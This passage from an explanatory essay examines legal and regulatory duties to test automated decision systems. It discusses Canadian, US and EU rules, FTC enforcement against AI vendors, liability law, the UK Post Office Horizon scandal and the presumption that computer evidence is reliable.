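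The public or its representatives would then have to approve the report. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the council's permission to use surveillance technology, and the council discusses each request at a public meeting. Green proposes that American state and federal agencies publish their plans, invite comments and explain how they took the comments into account, as they do when they write new regulations.

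It is hard to say whether this would have stopped Robodebt. The officials who left income averaging out of a Cabinet proposal might have left it out of a public report too. But a public report would have reached welfare lawyers and people with irregular earnings, who were much more likely than ministers to ask how the department would calculate fortnightly income. Public approval is a weaker safeguard when a system targets unpopular people, because voters may be happy with a fraud score that is hard on claimants.

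Wang and colleagues want developers to justify predictive optimization before anyone uses it, and they turned its seven flaws into a list of 27 questions. *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)* recommends the list to campaigners challenging a system and to developers checking their own. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) proposes similar questions about whether a prediction task is legitimate and whether the data suit it. A college that had to answer such questions before buying a dropout score might notice that it had no plan for helping the students the score identified. But nobody has to answer either set of questions, and neither has a regulator who can reject bad answers.

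### What governments already require

Canada, the United States and the European Union have all written duties of this kind into their rules.

| Rules | Who must show that the system works | Testing before use | If the system falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | The federal department using it | Checks on the data for bias and errors, plus expert review of riskier systems | Internal discipline for the department, and a way for the person affected to challenge the decision |
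| US memorandum on federal use of AI | The federal agency using it | Tests that reflect expected real-world results | The agency must stop using it until it complies, unless an official grants a waiver |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly the developer | Tests against measures and thresholds that the developer set in advance | The developer must correct, withdraw or recall it, and can face fines |

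Canadian departments have had to follow the Directive on Automated Decision-Making since 2020. A department fills in a questionnaire about the system, and the score places the system in one of four impact levels. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. The department must publish the questionnaire results and monitor the system once it is running. The directive is more specific about bias and data quality than about accuracy, and it sets no limit on how often a system may be wrong.

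The American rules come from the White House budget office, which replaced a Biden-era version in April 2025. They apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is the main basis for a decision with serious effects on someone's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies had until April 2026 to test these systems, assess their impact, train the staff who use them and offer people an appeal. If an agency can't see a vendor's code, it must test the product by running cases through it and checking the output, so a vendor can't avoid testing by calling its method a trade secret. The rules cover only federal agencies, so they wouldn't have applied to MiDAS, a Michigan state system, and don't apply to local police who use face recognition.

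The AI Act's high-risk duties cover private employers and lenders as well as public bodies. Developers will have to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, state it in the instructions and keep checking performance after the sale. Most will assess their own products. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Legislators have postponed the duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems such as hiring tools and benefits scores, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval.

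None of the three specifies what share of a system's accusations or refusals must be right. This is reasonable because a flag that is right 16% of the time may justify opening a file but not stopping a payment. But a law could require the agency to state in advance what it will do with a flag, how reliable flags must be for that use, and what evidence shows that they are. Without such a statement, whatever accuracy the product has may be treated as "appropriate".

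The European rules also leave a gap because hospitals will have to monitor an alarm but won't generally have to repeat the validation before switching it on. Even if the developer tested the alarm carefully before selling it, as the law requires, it could do badly at a hospital with different patients.

### How many cases an agency has to check

The usual objection to these duties is that testing costs too much. For wrongful accusations, it can be surprisingly cheap. Suppose an agency picks *n* of its system's accusations at random, investigates each one thoroughly, and finds that all of them are right. If a share *e* of all its accusations were really wrong, the chance of such a clean result would be

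(1 − *e*)^*n*.

In the earlier benefits example, the agency needed to be 80% sure before accusing anyone. If only 80% of its accusations were right, the chance of finding 14 right ones in a row would be about 4%, so 14 in a row would be reasonable evidence that it meets the standard. One caseworker could check them in three weeks, even at a full day each. MiDAS would probably have failed on the first or second case. To show that fewer than 1% of accusations are wrong, the agency would need about 300 right ones in a row.

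Finding out what a system misses costs far more. The imaginary fraud system overlooks five guilty people among the 9,410 it doesn't flag. A caseworker who checked 300 of those files at random would most likely find none of them, and would learn little about how many the system missed. Rare disasters are also expensive to rule out by testing alone. A legislature worried about cost could start with the test that protects innocent people, because it is also the cheapest.

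Testing can be worth its price even if it rarely changes anything. Robodebt's compensation alone came to about A$587 million, so a proper trial costing A$1 million would have been worth the money if it had more than a 1-in-587 chance of stopping the scheme. The argument is weaker for a small town that wants to use software on 200 cases a year, because a test could cost more than all the mistakes it prevented. The town might do better with simple rules its staff can read.

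### Paying for failures afterwards

If nobody tests a system before it causes harm, the law may still punish the vendor or compensate the victims. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* argues that lawyers already have tools for products that don't work, often easier to use than new rules about algorithms. It mostly discusses American law, beginning with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency.

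The FTC can act against any misleading claim that matters to a buyer. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that anyone believed the claim. It can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. It has used both powers against AI companies and their customers.

| Company | What the FTC alleged | Outcome |
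|---|---|---|
| Workado | Advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, when a test on general writing put it at 53% | In 2025, an order to stop making unsupported claims and notify customers |
| Evolv | Said its school scanners would detect weapons reliably, but they missed a seven-inch knife that was later used in a stabbing | In 2024, a settlement that let some schools cancel their contracts |
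| IntelliVision | Claimed without adequate evidence that its face recognition had no racial or gender bias | In 2025, an order against unsupported claims |
| DoNotPay | Sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one | In 2025, a $193,000 payment and a notice to customers |
| Rite Aid | Used face recognition to look for shoplifters without testing its accuracy, and wrongly accused customers | In 2023, a five-year ban on using it for surveillance |

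American law expects a company to have evidence for a factual claim before advertising it, so these cases usefully shift the burden of proof from buyers to sellers. The developer of Workado's detector, for example, had trained it mainly on academic writing but sold it for every kind of writing, and buyers had no easy way to find that out.

The outcomes are mild, though. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first offence of this sort, only for breaking the order that follows. Most of the orders protect the software's customers rather than the people they use it to judge. A school could get out of its contract with Evolv, but the Workado order gives nothing to a student whose teacher relied on the company's detector and wrongly accused him of using a chatbot. A vendor can also avoid these cases by claiming less, as face recognition companies do when they tell police to treat a match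 as only a lead. Rite Aid is the exception, because the FTC acted against the organisation that used the software.

Enforcement also depends on who runs the FTC. In December 2025 the agency cancelled its year-old order against Rytr, a company whose AI could write fake customer reviews, saying the order burdened innovation.

Raji and co-authors describe three other routes. One is product liability law, which lets someone injured by a defective product sue the maker even if somebody else bought it. That would suit people harmed by decision systems, who almost never choose the software. But when the paper came out in 2022, defective software had never led to a product liability verdict in the United States. Courts weren't sure that software counts as a product, and they tend to reject these claims if the victim has lost only money. Courts would also have trouble deciding how much testing is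 enough, since no amount can guarantee software without bugs. Raji and co-authors answer that the cases they discuss are easier, because the products can't do their basic job and should never have gone on sale.

American courts have since become slightly more willing to hold makers of automated systems liable. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly liable for a death in a crash where the driver was relying on its Autopilot software, though that software was part of a car. In the EU, a new directive will treat software as a product from December 2026. Judges will be able to order companies to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if the technology makes one too hard to prove. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, so it may not help a family that loses its benefits, because that loss is mostly financial.

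Warranty law protects the buyer. A seller who knows what the customer wants a product for, and knows that the customer is relying on the seller's judgment, implicitly promises that it is fit for that purpose. If it isn't, the buyer can usually recover roughly what it cost. A county that pays $200,000 for a useless risk score may get its money back, but the families it wrongly investigated get nothing. Sellers often exclude even the buyer's protection. In Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill*, a member of the House of Lords points out that for at least 20 years software sellers have commonly refused in their contracts to guarantee that the product is free of errors.

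Fraud law can lead to much larger damages and even to prison, but the victim has to show that the seller knowingly misrepresented the product. This may favour a vendor that never tested the product, because it can say it believed its marketing claims.

Raji and co-authors add that discrimination claims become easier if a tool doesn't work. An employer whose hiring software disadvantages women may be able to defend it by showing that it predicts job performance, which is impossible if the software predicts nothing. So the random hiring program in the earlier example would be hard to defend if it ever produced unequal results, even though it could pass a bias audit.

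Liability could also make an indifferent agency more careful. In the earlier calculation, an agency that felt only 1% of the harm done by its wrong accusations was willing to accuse people when it was 4% sure. If one victim in ten won full compensation, the agency would feel about a tenth of the harm, and its threshold would rise to about 29%, still far below the 80% that would be right if it felt all of it. Liability works well only if most victims find out what happened to them and can afford to sue. Many never learn that software was involved, so requiring systems to be tested before use can protect people who would never get to court.

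### Horizon and the computer that was always right

The British Post Office scandal shows what can happen when the law puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Until 2000, prosecutors could use a computer-produced document under English law only if they showed that the computer had been working properly or that any fault hadn't affected the document. According to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended abolishing this requirement in 1997 because it thought most computer errors were either obvious or caused by typing in the wrong data. Parliament agreed, and courts went back to presuming that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

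The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Faults in Horizon could make money appear to be missing, and these errors weren't obvious because a false shortfall looked the same on screen as a real one. The Post Office told the subpostmasters who ran the branches to cover the losses, and it prosecuted many who couldn't.

In principle, if a defendant could show that the software might have gone wrong, the prosecution had to prove that it hadn't. But the evidence needed to show this, such as Fujitsu's records of known faults, was inside the system. According to the *Computer Weekly* article, subpostmasters could only point to the shortfalls. The judge who ruled on the software in 2019 recognised that the side without access to Horizon had to explain what was wrong with it, although the other side, which had access, had no matching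 duty to reveal what might be unreliable.

Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, blamed the Horizon computer system for a shortfall of about £74,000, and her lawyers repeatedly asked for information about its faults. A jury convicted her in 2010, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021, along with those of 38 others. Many subpostmasters never challenged Horizon at trial because they pleaded guilty to false accounting in the hope of avoiding a theft charge.

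The Post Office often defended Horizon by saying that it handled vast numbers of transactions without trouble. That was true, but it was poor evidence of theft in any particular branch. Suppose 10,000 branches each do their accounts once a month and the software gets 99.9% of the accounts right. It will produce about 120 false shortfalls a year. If 60 subpostmasters a year steal, only a third of the shortfalls result from theft. A jury that presumes the computer is right will also convict the innocent subpostmasters in the other two-thirds of cases.

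A public inquiry led by a retired judge, Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. He found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make mistakes, yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". He also heard that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

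Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* reports that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* puts compensation at about £1.73 billion for more than 14,000 claimants by the end of September 2026, or roughly £120,000 each. Most claimants had lost money but had not been convicted.

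### How much of the blame belongs to the presumption

The Ministry of Justice told BCS, the professional body for computing, that the injustices came from "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence", and that changing the presumption wouldn't prevent such failures. This argument has some merit. The Post Office had a duty to hand over evidence that would help the defence and often didn't, so it might have ignored a stricter rule too.

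The older law's record gives some support to the ministry's position. Before Horizon, some branches used an accounting program called Capture, between 1992 and 2000. Lloyd reports that a 2024 investigation found Capture was probably also faulty. The Post Office prosecuted people over Capture shortfalls while the old requirement was still in force. A prosecutor could meet that requirement with a statement that the computer had been working normally, and someone who sincerely trusted the software would have signed one willingly.

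The presumption that software is reliable made it much easier to hide evidence. A prosecutor who has to prove reliability must bring the software's fault records to court or explain why they are missing, but the presumption lets the prosecutor leave them out. It is odd for English courts to presume that an accounting program is reliable when they let lawyers cross-examine a human witness about her eyesight and motives.

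### Where reform stands

The government asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. It wanted any reform to cover output that software generates, such as accounts or the results of automated fraud detection, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings, which a device merely records. The consultation closed that April and, according to its web page, the government had not yet responded in September 2026.

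Some members of the House of Lords tried to move faster. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment on computer evidence, as Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. The legal charity JUSTICE supported it in a briefing to Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026). A revised version, considered in March, would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Hansard reports that she withdrew the amendment after encouraging talks with the minister. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters for years, had the impression that the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases.

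It is doubtful that those rules can abolish the presumption about computers. In June 2026 the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026), which writes them, agreed that the rules couldn't determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because the common law governs that. The presumption is also part of the common law. If the same reasoning applies, the committee could make prosecutors disclose more about their software, but only Parliament or the judges could abolish the presumption.

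The main argument against abolition is that it would slow the courts. Computer evidence appears in huge numbers of fraud, sexual offence and driving cases, and EMM Legal's *‘Hard Cases Make Bad Laws’* says reform could bring one of the biggest changes to prosecutors' obligations in a generation. The March amendment mostly avoided this problem, because a court would have had to examine the software only if someone had a reasonable challenge to it. Lord Arbuthnot also quoted a letter from the minister describing stricter requirements in France, Germany and India, and remarked that criminal justice there had not ground to a halt.

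American judges have considered a proposed Rule 707 of the federal rules of evidence. According to National Law Review, the rule would require anyone offering AI output in court to show that it rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The committee responsible for the proposal reviewed it in May 2026 (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

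A court rule like this would also strengthen the duty to test software before using it. An organisation that had validated its system and kept a list of known faults could answer a challenge quickly, while one that hadn't would risk losing the case.

### Whether these duties have changed anything

Organisations have withdrawn some systems, but mostly because outsiders exposed their problems. Wang and colleagues report that Epic stopped selling its one-size-fits-all sepsis model after an independent study and a series of news reports. They also report that Oregon dropped a tool for deciding which families to investigate, after critics said a similar tool in Pennsylvania was racially biased. In Poland, a system for sorting unemployed people classed single mothers as the least employable. Recanati (2024), in *Automated Decision-Making in Government and the Risk to Democratic Norms*, reports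 that the constitutional court ruled against the system in 2018 and that the government said it would scrap it.

Withdrawing a system can also achieve less than it seems to. Many hospitals kept Epic's original model for years after Epic stopped selling it. Rite Aid had stopped using face recognition three years before the FTC banned the company from using it.

Compliance with duties to publish seems poor. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 audits. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because employers must publish an audit only if their software plays a large enough part in the decision, and they judge that for themselves. The city found one possible violation among 32 companies, but when state auditors later checked the same companies,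 they found at least 17.

Researchers counted about 300 automated tools in Canada's federal government in 2024, when departments had published only about 20 impact assessments, though many of the tools may not have needed one. In the United States, Biden-era rules gave agencies until December 2024 to comply, but agencies obtained extensions for more than 200 systems, which was most of the systems the rules covered.

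These figures show whether organisations filed the paperwork, but not whether anyone made fewer mistakes. Researchers could find out by comparing error rates in agencies that had to test their systems with rates in similar agencies that didn't. Europe's postponement will make this harder to study before 2028. The duties may work mainly by discouraging agencies from buying bad systems, which would leave no withdrawals to count.

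### Forms without tests

An agency can comply with a duty to assess its software without learning anything about it. Under Canada's questionnaire, a system that scores between 51% and 75% is placed at the third level of impact, where a person must make the final decision. If the department reports enough precautions, the score falls by 15%, so a system that scored 55% would drop to the second level, where it can decide cases alone. The reduction is reasonable if the precautions work, but the department answers the questions itself.

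The remedy is to ask for results rather than descriptions of procedures. "How many of the last 100 accusations did you check, and how many were wrong?" is much harder to answer without doing the work than "Do you have a process for monitoring accuracy?", which needs only a yes. It also helps if someone other than the organization being questioned picks the cases. Raji and co-authors observe that companies seldom publish their internal audits, and think that AI's failures are most visible in health care partly because medicine already had rigorous ways of evaluating products.

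### Tests that go out of date

A system can pass a sound test and get worse afterwards. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospitals switched off Epic's sepsis alarm because the pandemic had changed their mix of patients and the alarm kept going off without good reason. A fraud score can also become less accurate when the benefit rules change. A vendor may replace the language model behind a product several times a year, so earlier test results may not apply to the model in use.

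An agency can detect a rise in errors by continuing to test the system, but small samples won't reveal much. If the error rate rises from 2% to 6%, a monthly check of 50 cases will find about three errors instead of one, which could easily be chance. A check of 300 cases will find about 18 instead of six, which the agency should notice. The agency could save effort by checking a few cases every month and a larger number whenever the law, the software or the population changes. Its contract should also require the vendor to announce updates so that the agency knows when to retest.

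### Testing the people as well

Most of these rules require proof that the software performs well, but not that the staff it would replace do. When the evidence is unclear, Green would leave the decision to people by default. That can be a mistake. In an earlier example, an agency's staff got 8% of 10,000 cases wrong, while a formula would have got 5% wrong. If a regulator only allows software with an error rate of 3% or less, the agency will keep its staff and make 800 mistakes a year instead of 500.

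A fairer test would give the same files to the staff alone, the software alone, and the staff using the software, and have someone else determine the right answers. This wouldn't cost much more than testing only the software, because establishing the right answers is usually the expensive part. Agencies may still resist it, because staff could worry about their jobs and a department that measured its own error rate would have to explain it to everyone it had wronged.

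Outperforming staff shouldn't always be enough to justify using software. In the benefits example, if 40% of caseworkers' accusations are wrong and 30% of the software's are, the software is an improvement, but neither is accurate enough to accuse anyone. Software with an incorrect rule will also give a claimant the same wrong answer every time she applies, whereas fifty caseworkers tend to make different mistakes.
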